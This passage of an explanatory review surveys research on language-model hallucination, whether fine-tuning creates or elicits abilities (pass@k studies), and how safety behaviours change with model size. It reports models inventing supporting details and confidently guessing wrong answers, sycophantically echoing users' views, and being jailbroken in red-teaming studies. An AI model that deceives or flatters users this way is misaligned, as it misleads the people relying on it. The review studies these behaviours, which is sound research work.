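The difference in speed is uncertain because only six models had clear enough curves for both measures, and preferences levelled off first in five of them (p = 0.06). The study also examined further pre-training, not fine-tuning on ratings or rewards. Even so, it helps explain why models that imitated ChatGPT impressed raters without becoming more accurate. Doll and colleagues warn that a model can sound like a medical specialist before it has learned the facts, and that reinforcement learning with an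 AI judge could reward it for doing so. Model size remained the main influence on multiple-choice accuracy throughout.

### GPT-4.5, o3 and o4-mini

In early 2025, OpenAI released models that it had improved in different ways. GPT-4.5 was its largest model at the time and had much more pre-training than GPT-4o. OpenAI trained o3 and the smaller o4-mini, like the earlier o1, with large-scale reinforcement learning to write out long chains of reasoning before answering.

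OpenAI tested them on PersonQA, a set of questions about people based on public facts. It published the February results in the system card, a report on a model's safety tests, for GPT-4.5 (OpenAI, 2025) and the April results in the card for o3 and o4-mini (OpenAI, 2025). Both cards list accuracy and a "hallucination rate", a hallucination being a false statement that the model presents as fact, but they don't specify what the rate is a percentage of. The last two columns below are based on the assumption that it is a percentage of all questions, which is consistent with accuracy and the hallucination rate never adding up to more than 100%.

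| PersonQA | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Wrong, as a share of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (February) | 28% | 52% | 20% | 65% |
| o1 (February) | 55% | 20% | 25% | 27% |
| GPT-4.5 (February) | 78% | 19% | 3% | 20% |
| o1 (April) | 47% | 16% | 37% | 25% |
| o3 (April) | 59% | 33% | 8% | 36% |
| o4-mini (April) | 36% | 48% | 16% | 57% |

A greater willingness to answer can't fully explain GPT-4.5's lead. On this reading, o3 declined 8% of the questions. Even if it had answered all of those correctly, it would have scored 67%, 11 points below GPT-4.5. By the same calculation, GPT-4o would have scored 48%. GPT-4.5 most likely had stored more facts or could recall them more reliably.

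In the April results, o3 answered 12 percentage points more of the questions correctly than o1, and 17 points more incorrectly. It attempted many more questions, and most of the extra answers were wrong. OpenAI says that o3 "tends to make more claims overall", both accurate and inaccurate, and that the cause needs more research. It also says that o4-mini's poor results were expected, because smaller models know less about the world and tend to hallucinate more.

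The change from o1 to o3 was smaller on SimpleQA, a set of about 4,000 short factual questions. Accuracy rose from 47% to 49%, while wrong answers rose from 44% to 51%. The smaller o4-mini got 20% right and 79% wrong. The news site Futurism, citing an OpenAI chart, reported that GPT-4.5 was wrong more than a third of the time, compared with 61.8% for GPT-4o and 80.3% for o3-mini.

This comparison doesn't cleanly separate the effects of pre-training and reinforcement learning, because OpenAI hasn't published the sizes of these models and *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) describes GPT-4.5 as a step forward in both pre-training and post-training. The scores for o1 also differ by 8 points between February and April, perhaps because OpenAI had updated the model. GPT-4.5's 19-point lead over o3 is more than twice that difference, but o3's 12-point lead over o1 is not much larger.

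In February, the reasoning model o1 answered almost twice as many questions correctly as GPT-4o and made far fewer errors, so reinforcement learning doesn't always make a model guess more.

### Longer reasoning changes willingness more than recall

In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) studied how reasoning affects factual recall by varying how long each model reasoned before answering. Comparing different models can't isolate that effect, because they may also differ in what they know. The researchers tested 14 models without search tools, including GPT-5, whose reasoning version OpenAI lists as the successor to o3. They told most models to answer only if sure and otherwise say "I don't know".

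Most models did not become consistently more accurate when they reasoned for longer. At its highest setting, o4-mini used more than eight times as many reasoning tokens as at its lowest, but its accuracy barely changed. Many models also gave more wrong answers. On SimpleQA, the share of questions answered wrongly rose by 9 percentage points for GPT-5, by more than 15 for GPT-5 mini and by 25 for gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI.

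Most of the new errors came from questions that the models had previously declined to answer, including 95% of those made by gpt-oss-20b. xAI's Grok-3 mini, by contrast, made fewer errors with more reasoning. In 93% of the cases where it stopped giving a wrong answer, it declined to answer instead of finding the right one. In both models, longer reasoning changed the number of errors mainly by changing how often the model answered, rather than by helping it remember more.

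The reasoning text suggests how a model can become more willing to guess. In one example, gpt-oss-20b first wrote that a researcher had received an honour "maybe in 2005". It then invented supporting details and ended up fairly confident in the date, which was wrong. When it reasoned only briefly, it had declined to answer the same question.

Zhao and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for the limit. Nobody can work out an arbitrary fact, such as a stranger's birthday, from general principles. If the model's parameters contain no information about the date, more computation with the same parameters can't supply any. In the notation of information theory, with A for the true answer, W for the parameters and Y for the model's reply,

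I(A; Y) ≤ I(A; W)

where I is the amount of information that one quantity carries about the other.

The inequality limits what a model can recall, but a quick answer may not reach that limit. The researchers note that some reasoning can still be better than none, which is consistent with o1's lead over GPT-4o. Google's Gemini 2.5 models also gained over 6 points on SimpleQA when their reasoning allowance rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens, because the smaller allowance often cut off their reasoning. Doubling the allowance to 2,048 tokens brought no further gain. Questions that require combining several facts left more room for improvement, and GPT-5 scored 3 to 5 points higher on these at its medium reasoning setting than at its low one.

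### Reinforcement learning can teach false facts

The results so far fit a division in which pre-training stores facts and later training determines how a model uses them. But in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, Atmakuru and Goyal (2026) found that reinforcement learning can also worsen a model's stored knowledge.

In the usual method, the reward depends only on the final answer, but training makes the whole successful attempt more likely, including the reasoning. Suppose a model is asked to name the world's highest mountain. In its reasoning, it writes that Mount Everest is in Arizona, then it correctly answers "Mount Everest". The reward also reinforces the false statement. This matters less in mathematics, where trying a wrong path and going back can help the model find a solution.

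The researchers trained six open models on trivia questions and on questions about a set of stories. About 25% to 55% of the sentences in the models' reasoning contained a false statement. After training, the models were 4.8 points more likely to choose one of their own rewarded false statements on a multiple-choice test. The increase was only 0.2 points for false statements about questions they had not trained on. The effect was almost the same when a model had corrected the false statement later in its reasoning. The models also became 7.2 points less likely, on average, to decline questions about these statements.

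A multiple-choice test doesn't show how often a model would produce the same error unprompted. The options were the false statement and three distractors, so a model that chose the false statement didn't necessarily assign it a higher probability than the truth. But the probability that the models assigned to the false statements also jumped after the reward and stayed higher. The effect was strongest on the questions that were hardest for the models, where they also have the least knowledge to contradict the error.

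### Why scoring rules reward guessing

Language models still make confident errors, although developers could train them to say "I don't know" more often. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that these errors begin in pre-training and that later training and testing encourage models to guess.

Their account of pre-training starts from the task of telling true statements from false ones. A model that can't do this will sometimes produce false statements. If a birthday rarely or never appears in the training text, nothing distinguishes the true date from the other possible dates. So a model that has learned the general form of such sentences will give some probability to each date, and nearly all of those dates are wrong.

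The second part of the argument is that most tests reward guessing. They give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model with even a 1% chance of being right scores higher on average by guessing than by declining to answer. A developer who trains or selects models for high scores on such tests will therefore favour those that guess.

Vempala (2025), one of the paper's authors, proposed a different rule in a talk about the work. A right answer would still earn one point and "I don't know" would earn nothing, but a wrong answer would lose points. If the penalty is c, the average score from answering is

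p − c × (1 − p)

If a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses c points, and not answering scores zero, the expected score for answering is above zero only when the probability of being right is greater than c / (1 + c). With a penalty of 1, a model should answer if it is more than 50% likely to be right. The threshold rises to 75% with a penalty of 3 and 90% with a penalty of 9. A test could state the penalty in advance so that a model can adjust how cautious it is.

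The scoring rule affects how OpenAI's models compare. On accuracy alone, o3 beat o1 on PersonQA in April by 59 points to 47. With a penalty of 1 point for each wrong answer, o1 would have won by 31 to 26, and it would lead at any penalty above about 0.7. GPT-4.5's February results would give it 59 points with a penalty of 1, so it would keep its lead even when errors are penalized.

Kalai and colleagues' argument explains well why models attempt questions they are likely to get wrong, but it doesn't explain every change in behaviour. Grok-3 mini became more cautious as it reasoned for longer, and the false statements that Atmakuru and Goyal studied spread through rewards for correct answers. A penalty for wrong answers can't supply missing knowledge, and its benefit depends on whether a model's confidence is lower when its answers are doubtful. The biographies show that this is true to some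 extent even of a 7-billion-parameter model. Training on its confidence removed about three and a half wrong claims for every correct one lost.

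## Whether fine-tuning adds abilities or brings out existing ones

A fine-tuned model that solves more problems than its base model may have learned something new, or it may do more reliably what the base model already did occasionally. If fine-tuning only improves reliability, as the superficial alignment hypothesis implies, then pre-training limits what a model can do, and getting past that limit requires a better base model.

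We can test whether fine-tuning created an ability or brought out an existing one by giving the base model many attempts at a problem that the fine-tuned model solves. The base model should eventually solve the problem if it already had the ability, and keep failing if fine-tuning created it.

Researchers have mostly run this test on reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, because a program can mark hundreds of attempts at each problem.

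### Counting successes over many attempts

The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Nobody knows p exactly, so researchers sample n attempts (at least k of them), count the c correct ones and calculate

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain no correct attempt. Suppose 2 of 10 attempts are correct. There are 252 ways to choose five attempts and 56 of them contain only wrong ones, so pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or 78%. Putting 2/10 into the simpler formula would give 67%, and estimates made that way are too low on average.

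A benchmark score is the average of pass@k over all the problems. For example, a base model might have a 2% chance of solving each of 100 problems, while a tuned version has a 90% chance on 60 of them and no chance on the other 40.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 54% |
| 10 | 18% | 60% |
| 46 | 61% | 60% |
| 256 | 99% | 60% |

The tuned model solves far more problems when each model gets one attempt, but by the 46th attempt the base model has solved more. Training made 60 problems easy for the tuned model but also made it unable to solve 40 others.

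### Base models catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found crossings like this in real models. They compared Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and a Llama model with 8 billion before and after reinforcement learning on maths problems, allowing up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The trained models scored higher with one attempt, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the base models caught up and usually passed them. On the Minerva maths test, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. Tests on programming and on maths problems with images gave similar results.

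The team also tested one 7-billion-parameter model at different points during its training on Omni-MATH, a set of competition problems. The scores below are the percentages of problems it solved from MATH500, which is easier, and from the part of Omni-MATH held back from training.

| Training steps | Omni-MATH, 1 attempt | Omni-MATH, 256 attempts | MATH500, 1 attempt | MATH500, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
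| 0 (base) | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

The first 150 training steps produced most of the gain at one attempt and barely lowered the score at 256 attempts. The next 300 steps added about 3 points at one attempt on Omni-MATH but lowered the score at 256 attempts by more than 4. Yue and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning narrows the range of problems a model can solve, but these figures suggest that the narrowing comes mainly from continuing to train after most of the gain has been made. They also tried six reinforcement learning algorithms, and the models trained with each one scored slightly higher than the base model on MATH500 at 256 attempts.

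Comparing which problems each model solved gives more direct evidence that fine-tuning brings out existing abilities. On AIME24, a set of 30 problems from a US maths competition, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 and the trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a sample of about 50 programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained one solved 20, including one that the starting model had not.

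*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a similar check on 29 school maths problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model got right only after training. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. But the problems were fairly easy, and the base model solved them in 23.5% of single attempts. In another experiment, training for 2,000 steps beyond an apparent plateau raised accuracy from 30% to 41% even under lenient marking, so some of the improvement went beyond learning the required answer format.

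Imitating a stronger model gave a different result from reinforcement learning. Yue and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model. It scored well above its base model at every number of attempts tested. Unlike reinforcement learning, which trains on the model's own attempts, this kind of imitation brings in solutions from outside.

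### A few decisive tokens

Changing a small number of tokens can produce a large gain in accuracy. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, ran Qwen3-4B-Base alongside a copy trained with reinforcement learning. The base model generated the text wherever both models had the same most likely next token. At the remaining positions, about 4% of the total, the researchers used the trained model's most likely token.

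| Method, on 120 AIME problems | Solved at 1 attempt |
|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% |
| Base model, made to start with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| Base model's own favourite token at disagreements | 14.7% |
| Trained model's favourite token at disagreements | 18.4% |
| Trained model | 19.3% |

The trained model usually begins its replies with "Alright," and starting the base model's replies with that word recovered about a third of the trained model's advantage. The tokens borrowed from the trained model also nearly doubled the length of the replies, to about 6,200 tokens, although the base model still wrote most of the text.

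This mostly fits elicitation, since the base model could carry out the solutions once it was started on the right approach, but it would not reliably have chosen that approach itself. Always taking the base model's most probable option at the points of disagreement recovered only half of the gain. A sampling method that makes all of the base model's likely choices even more likely brought no consistent improvement on AIME. Reinforcement learning had changed particular choices, which is more than a general increase in the probability of what the model already tended to produce.

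The combination also solved 67.5% of the problems within 256 attempts, compared with 61.4% for the trained model. So a model can get most of the accuracy gain while losing less variety, but running two models at once takes too much compute to be practical.

### New solutions hidden in the total

A model can learn to solve new problems even when the total number it can solve falls. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen maths model and tracked the problems it had initially failed in all 256 attempts. The model began to solve some of them early in training, but it stopped solving a larger number of problems that it had solved before.

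Their explanation starts from the eight attempts that the model makes at each problem during training. If one of the eight is correct, the estimated chance of success is 1/8, and pass@256 is

1 − (7/8)^256

which differs from 1 by about 10⁻¹⁵. More training on that problem can hardly improve pass@256, but it can make the model favour one kind of solution and abandon others that it needs elsewhere. Most training goes to problems like this. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through the training data, the average score on two hard tests rose from 37.3% to 37.7% at one attempt and fell from 75.2% to 70.6% at 256.

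Even without training, some problems would move in and out of the solvable group by chance. If a model solves a problem once in 400 attempts on average, it has about a 47% chance of solving it in any batch of 256, so a second batch could easily give a different result. A second experiment by Chen and colleagues is more convincing. They trained only on problems with no correct attempt among the eight, and pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests. Because there were no correct attempts to reinforce, this training could work only by making the wrong attempts less likely.

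### Longer training and a search agent

Yue and colleagues left open whether much more reinforcement learning would take a model beyond what its base model can do. In *Scaling Up RL* (2025), NVIDIA tried a long run on a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions. The run used about 136,000 problems in maths, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following, and took about 16,000 processor-hours. To keep the model from settling on a narrow set of answers, the researchers sampled its answers with a lot of randomness and penalised it slightly for moving away from an earlier version of itself. They periodically replaced that version with a newer one so that the penalty would not hold back progress.

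NVIDIA reports average improvements of 14.7% in maths, 13.9% in programming and 54.8% on logic puzzles. These scores measure accuracy at a single attempt, so they show that long training can keep helping but not whether the starting model could have found the same answers with more tries. Part of the gain on puzzles came from formatting, because the starting model often put its answers in the wrong markup. The trained model made little progress on some harder puzzle types, which the researchers attributed to missing reasoning skills or background knowledge.

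The evidence for new abilities is stronger in *KARL* (2026), a Databricks report on an agent that answers questions by searching a collection of documents. The agent can take up to 200 steps, and when its record of the search gets too long, it summarizes the record and continues. Databricks trained an open model, GLM 4.5 Air, on synthetic questions to build the agent.

One version learned to write reports from biomedical abstracts, and its score rose from 66 to 85 over three rounds of training. Reports can earn partial credit, so the researchers replaced pass@k with max@k, the highest score among k attempts. Max@k improved at every k tested, up to 16. The trained agent's best of two attempts scored higher than the starting model's best of 16.

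Another version learned to identify a person or thing from several clues. The researchers sorted the questions by how often the starting model had answered them correctly in 16 attempts. Of the questions the starting model had failed every time, the trained agent answered 37.2% correctly in some attempts but not all. Of those the starting model had always answered correctly, the agent became less reliable on only 6.4%, and there were none that it always failed. The agent had not practised on any of these questions, because the training set left out those that the starting model always or never got right.

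But sixteen attempts are too few to rule out elicitation. In the invented example above, the tuned model was still far ahead after 16 attempts. A model with a 5% chance of answering a question fails 16 times in a row 44% of the time, and a second batch of 16 would then probably contain a success. Some of the 37.2% would therefore have moved without training. The max@k results don't have this problem, because they don't single out questions that went badly the first time, but they also stop at 16 attempts.

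Databricks also tested which part of the agent had improved, and found that most of the improvement came from writing better summaries. In the clue-solving task, the starting model scored 44% when it did both the searching and the summarising. The score rose to 54% when the trained agent wrote the summaries, and to 46% when the trained agent did only the searching. When the trained agent did both, the score was 57%.

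### What pass@k misses

A model can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, and this becomes more likely with more attempts. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that picked one at random each time would have a 64% chance of hitting the right one within 1,024 attempts. Language models don't guess like that, but they can still get a right answer by chance.

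Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers on problems their models rarely solved. On school maths, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME24, the base model had one for 5 of 6, leaving out one unclear case, and the trained model for 4 of 6. Lucky guesses raised both models' scores a little, but they don't seem to explain why the base models caught up. The base models also caught up on programming problems, where it is much harder to pass a set of tests by luck.

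Another weakness of pass@k is that it depends only on how often a model is right, so it can't distinguish a model that always uses the same method from one that can use five. In *What pass@k Cannot Measure*, Rath, Dandekar and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,500 school maths problems, some with reinforcement learning and others by imitating the model's own shortest correct solutions.

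| | Reinforcement learning | Imitation of own solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Solved at 1 attempt | 63.4% | 57.1% |
| Solved within 32 attempts | 96.9% | 97.2% |
| Change in different answers per problem | −1.30 | +0.56 |
| Variety of wording in correct solutions | 0.44 | 0.51 |

The variety score is the share of three-word sequences that are distinct among correct solutions to the same problem. It is better evidence of lost diversity than the number of different answers, which falls automatically as a model makes fewer mistakes. The two kinds of training look the same at 32 attempts, although reinforcement learning left the model with less varied solutions.

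Rath and colleagues also show that comparing trained models only with each other can mislead. On the hardest MATH problems, reinforcement learning beat imitation at one and two attempts, but the model without either kind of training scored higher than both at every number of attempts. Its lead over the imitation models was statistically clear up to four attempts, while its lead over the reinforcement learning models could be due to chance. Reinforcement learning therefore probably did less harm than imitation, and there was no sign that it improved the model.

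The most basic difficulty is that no experiment can show that a model would never succeed. If it fails 256 times, its chance of success could still be about 1% per attempt. A language model gives almost every possible text a probability above zero, so with unlimited attempts the base model could produce any answer, and every gain would count as elicitation. The distinction between adding an ability and eliciting one is therefore meaningful only for a stated number of attempts.

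### The free-energy account

*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* defines a model's "accessible support" as the set of behaviours it can produce with a realistic amount of sampling, searching and training. Under the paper's definition, training creates an ability only if it widens this set.

The account uses the mathematics of free energy from physics, with low energy standing for high reward. For reinforcement learning, this gives the same formula as emulated fine-tuning. Training multiplies the base model's probability for each reply by e^(reward/β), where β sets the penalty for moving away from the base model. Training can therefore make a small probability large, but it can't raise a probability of zero.

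Suppose a correct answer gets a reward of 1, a wrong one gets 0, and β is 0.1. Training then multiplies the probability of each correct answer by e¹⁰, about 22,000, before rescaling all the probabilities to add up to 1. If the base model was right once in a thousand attempts, the trained model is right 96% of the time. If it was right once in a million, the trained model is right only 2% of the time. A large jump in single-attempt accuracy therefore does not prove that training added a new ability.

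Reinforcement learning is held back because it can reward only the attempts that the model makes. A success that turns up once in a million attempts will probably never appear during training. In practice, the penalty on movement is often too weak to be the limit. Yue and colleagues removed it from their comparison of algorithms, and NVIDIA set its coefficient, β, to 0.0001.

The account distinguishes four situations.

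| The behaviour is | The base model | Training has to |
|---|---|---|
| Common | Produces it in ordinary use | Make it more consistent |
| Rare | Produces it in a few of many attempts | Find the successes and reward them |
| Behind a barrier | Almost never gets through all the steps | Add search, tools or rewards for single steps |
| Out of reach | Never produces it | Bring in new information |

A barrier can arise even when no single step is very hard. If a solution takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right 70% of the time, it completes the whole solution about once in 1,250 attempts. If a checker verifies each step and the model gets up to four tries at each, it completes the solution 85% of the time. Checking each step would therefore give the model something to learn from, whereas it would rarely earn a reward based only on the final answer.

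On this view, imitation can widen the range of problems a model can solve if the examples contain solutions it would not have found itself, as with the model that learned from DeepSeek-R1. Reinforcement learning should widen that range mainly when combined with search, tools or feedback along the way. KARL fits this prediction reasonably well, since its agent gets new information from documents and has to complete a long series of steps.

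This is a theoretical argument, and the paper has no experiments of its own. Under its definition, whether fine-tuning adds an ability also depends on how many attempts the model is allowed. If the base model solves a problem once in 500 attempts, the problem counts as beyond its ability when it is allowed 16 attempts, but not when it is allowed 5,000. That seems right for practical purposes, but it means that a claim to have created an ability is incomplete without the number of attempts.

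### Component skills and complete solutions

*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) proposes measuring two things about the base model before training. The first is how often it produces a complete correct solution, using pass@k with the largest feasible k. The second is how well it performs each component skill when told exactly which operation to carry out, and the overall score is the score for its weakest skill.

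If the model already produces some complete solutions, reinforcement learning should make them more frequent, and the score should improve most when the model gets few attempts. If the model has all the skills but rarely combines them, successful training should also raise the score when it gets many attempts, although training may fail because there are no successes to reward. If the model lacks a skill, the developer should teach it first.

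Qu tested this with two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds 3 to the first digit, dropping any carried ten. Applying F to 48213 gives 82134, and applying G to that gives 12134. Each problem required two to four operations, including both F and G. Three small models learned the operations by imitation, and some copies were also trained on 100 or 300 worked examples that combined them. All then went through the same reinforcement learning. The table gives the percentage of 150 new problems solved within 64 attempts, before and after reinforcement learning.

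| Learned by imitation | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| F, then 300 combinations | 3 → 38 | 2 → 24 | 9 → 55 |
| F and G | 0 → 0 | 0 → 50 | 0 → 0 |
| F and G, then 100 combinations | 18 → 48 | 63 → 99 | 7 → 32 |
| F and G, then 300 combinations | 89 → 100 | 99 → 100 | 53 → 97 |

All three models that had learned F and G separately performed each operation almost perfectly, but none solved any combined problems before reinforcement learning, and two still solved none afterwards. Reinforcement learning worked once the models had been given a hundred worked combinations, because they then solved combined problems often enough for it to reinforce their successes.

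Gemma is the exception. Its score on the test problems rose from 0 to 50% without it seeing any worked combinations. Qu's training logs showed that it had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts each, and those few successes gave reinforcement learning enough to start from. Whether reinforcement learning created the ability or amplified an existing one therefore depends on whether we judge by the test problems or the training problems.

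Reinforcement learning can reward only what a model already does, but it can still enable the model to solve new problems, because what the model learns from a lucky success on one problem can carry over to others it has always failed. This may also be why KARL improved on questions outside its training set.

The measure of component skills was less useful. Models that had learned F and then seen 300 combinations scored close to zero when asked to perform G by itself, yet they used G correctly within longer solutions. Qu accepts that the results don't show that testing the skills separately predicts anything more than the rate of complete solutions already predicts. The experiments also used tiny models and an artificial task whose component skills are known. It is much less clear how to divide a proof or a large program into parts.

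In *MobileLLM-R2*, Zhao, Chang and colleagues at Meta (2026) measured pass@16 minus pass@1 while pre-training a 2.5-billion-parameter model. This difference is the share of problems that the model can solve but usually doesn't, so it estimates how much post-training could improve the model. Late in pre-training, pass@1 kept rising while pass@16 levelled off or fell. The difference therefore shrank, and these later versions gained little from post-training. The choice of pre-training text also affected how well the model could later learn to work as an agent. Within the amounts of data the researchers tried, introducing agent skills only during post-training did not make up for leaving them out earlier.

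## Whether safety improves with size alone

Developers may call a model safe because it avoids repeating falsehoods, stands by a right answer when a user objects, refuses dangerous requests, protects private data, or completes a task without cheating. Increasing a model's size improves some of these behaviors and worsens others, so a single score like LaMDA's can hide opposite changes.

Some early studies compared base models of several sizes, or tuned models that had all received the same training. Most recent studies compare finished products, which often differ in both size and training.

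### Popular misconceptions

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a myth or false belief. One is what happens if you smash a mirror. The smallest GPT-3 model's answer was that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light, while the largest model's answer was seven years of bad luck. People often write about the superstition, so a model that predicts text better gives it a higher probability.

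The researchers judged whether each answer was true and whether it was informative, meaning potentially relevant to the question. An answer counted as true if it asserted nothing false, so "I have no comment" counted. The figures are percentages of all answers.

| | True | Informative | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 350 million parameters | 37.0 | 72.7 | 14.2 |
| GPT-3, 1.3 billion | 31.9 | 86.3 | 19.3 |
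| GPT-3, 6.7 billion | 23.6 | 95.5 | 19.3 |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 20.4 | 97.6 | 18.2 |
| GPT-3, 175 billion, with a prompt encouraging truthfulness | 58.1 | 63.3 | 21.4 |

The largest model gave far fewer true answers than the smallest, but slightly more that were both true and informative. The smallest model gave more true answers because 23% of its answers said very little, compared with 2% for the largest. The largest model was still more likely to mislead someone, since 80% of its answers contained a falsehood, compared with 63% for the smallest.

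A prompt encouraging truthfulness nearly tripled the large model's score. Most of that gain came from the model declining to answer, and the share of answers that were both true and informative rose by only 3 percentage points. A person with internet access gave true answers to 94% of the questions they tried, and 87% of their answers were both true and informative.

The test was harder on the largest GPT-3 than on the other models because Lin and colleagues had discarded questions that it consistently got right. But truthfulness also fell with size on the 380 questions they hadn't filtered this way, from 0.38 for the smallest model to 0.28 for the largest, on a scale from 0 to 1. On all the questions, it fell from 0.33 to 0.21. Larger models did better when the researchers changed a few words to turn the questions into ordinary trivia.

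Lin and colleagues tried the truthfulness prompt only on the largest model, so that result can't show whether prompting reverses the trend with size. Anthropic's models provide better evidence. On a multiple-choice version of the test, the larger ones were less truthful, as with GPT-3. After Anthropic trained the models to behave as though they always had a prompt asking for honest and harmless answers, truthfulness began to rise with size among the largest ones. The same was true of the largest versions of InstructGPT and of Gopher, whose developers had filtered its pre-training text more heavily. The improvement was very slow. If InstructGPT's trend continued in a straight line, a model with 10²⁰ parameters would score only 48%.

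By 2024 the relationship had reversed even in base models. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues ranked models by general capability and by multiple-choice TruthfulQA score. The correlation between the two rankings was 81% for chat models and 70% for base models, where 100% would mean an identical order. Better pre-training text may explain the change, but some newer models may also have seen the answers, since the questions had been public for three years.

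### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez, Ringer and colleagues, 2022) found that larger models more often repeated back a user's preferred answer. *Simple Synthetic Data Reduces Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2023) found the same in Google's PaLM models, with up to 540 billion parameters. Training PaLM to follow instructions made it more sycophantic, but a small amount of fine-tuning aimed at sycophancy made it less so.

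Ren and colleagues found the trend in a wider group of models, most of them from 2023 and early 2024. The correlation between general capability and avoiding sycophancy was −67% in chat models and −66% in base models, so more capable models tended to be more sycophantic. Because the correlation was nearly the same in base models, fine-tuning is unlikely to be the main reason. A more likely reason is that people who state an opinion online often get replies from others who share it, and models that predict text better learn this pattern more thoroughly.

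Some newer tests measure whether a model abandons a correct answer under pressure. *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* used such tests and found that larger tuned models abandoned correct answers less often. This doesn't overturn the earlier findings, because a model could keep its correct answer about a well-learned fact and still echo a user's political views.

### Resistance to provocation

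In red teaming, people deliberately try to make a model misbehave so that its developers can find weaknesses. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues at Anthropic (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, used it to compare models with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters. They tested four versions of each:

- a plain language model
- the same model with a prompt asking it to be helpful, honest and harmless
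- a version that wrote several replies and kept the least harmful
- a version trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback

The versions trained with reinforcement learning became harder to provoke into harmful responses as they grew. The other three showed no trend with size, so making a model larger helped only when it was also trained this way. A version with a flat trend could still have been safe.

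More recent tests don't show a general benefit from size, even among tuned models. In *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026) tested 32 open models from thirteen families, with 3 to 235 billion parameters. They measured the attack success rate, the number of unsafe responses divided by the number of unsafe requests. A response counted as unsafe if the answer or the reasoning before it contained harmful content. For each model, the researchers took the most successful kind of attack on each of five datasets and averaged the results, so the score is close to a worst case.

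Across the model families tested, safety had no consistent relationship with size. Google's larger Gemma models were safer than its smaller ones, while the GPT-OSS, Qwen and Llama families became less safe with size. The trends for Gemma and GPT-OSS are each based on only two models.

Training could greatly change the results even when model size stayed the same. After a Llama model with 70 billion parameters learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, the success rate of one kind of attack on one dataset rose from 7.9% to 58.6%. The training was meant to improve reasoning, and Li and colleagues argue that developers need to make safety an explicit goal at this stage too.

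These results don't contradict Anthropic's. Anthropic gave its models the same kinds of training at all three sizes and had people attack them in conversation. Li and colleagues tested models from many developers against mostly automated attacks, some of which tamper with text that ordinary chat users can't edit.

### One overall score, several directions

The largest recent comparison, *aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026), ran 46 tests on 121 models, grouped the tests into nine scores out of 100, and averaged these into an overall score. In Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family, the overall score rose from 59.0 at 0.8 billion parameters to 73.4 at 4 billion, then gained only about 3 more points by 27 billion. The researchers conclude that a model needs some minimum size to learn complex safety behaviour, and that beyond about 4 billion parameters its tuning matters more.

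The average hides large movements in opposite directions. The table shows five of the nine scores, and higher is always better.

| Qwen3.5 parameters | 0.8 billion | 2 billion | 4 billion | 9 billion | 27 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 59.0 | 63.5 | 73.4 | 74.9 | 76.3 |
| Avoiding false claims | 32.0 | 37.9 | 68.8 | 70.5 | 71.5 |
| Resisting jailbreaks | 54.5 | 62.8 | 98.6 | 98.8 | 99.5 |
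| Answering harmless requests | 69.0 | 72.9 | 78.5 | 78.7 | 79.6 |
| Handling harmful requests safely | 94.8 | 96.3 | 85.2 | 86.6 | 85.6 |
| Protecting privacy | 65.9 | 59.5 | 51.0 | 52.7 | 48.4 |

Gains in resisting jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's refusals) and in avoiding false claims account for more than half of the rise in the overall score. The last two scores fell.

Much of the change happened between 2 and 4 billion parameters, where the score for resisting jailbreaks rose by 36 points and the score for handling harmful requests fell by 11. Doubling the parameters seems unlikely to have caused both changes. Deniz and colleagues treat the models in each family as having had the same post-training, but such an abrupt change suggests the smaller models may have had different tuning or default settings.

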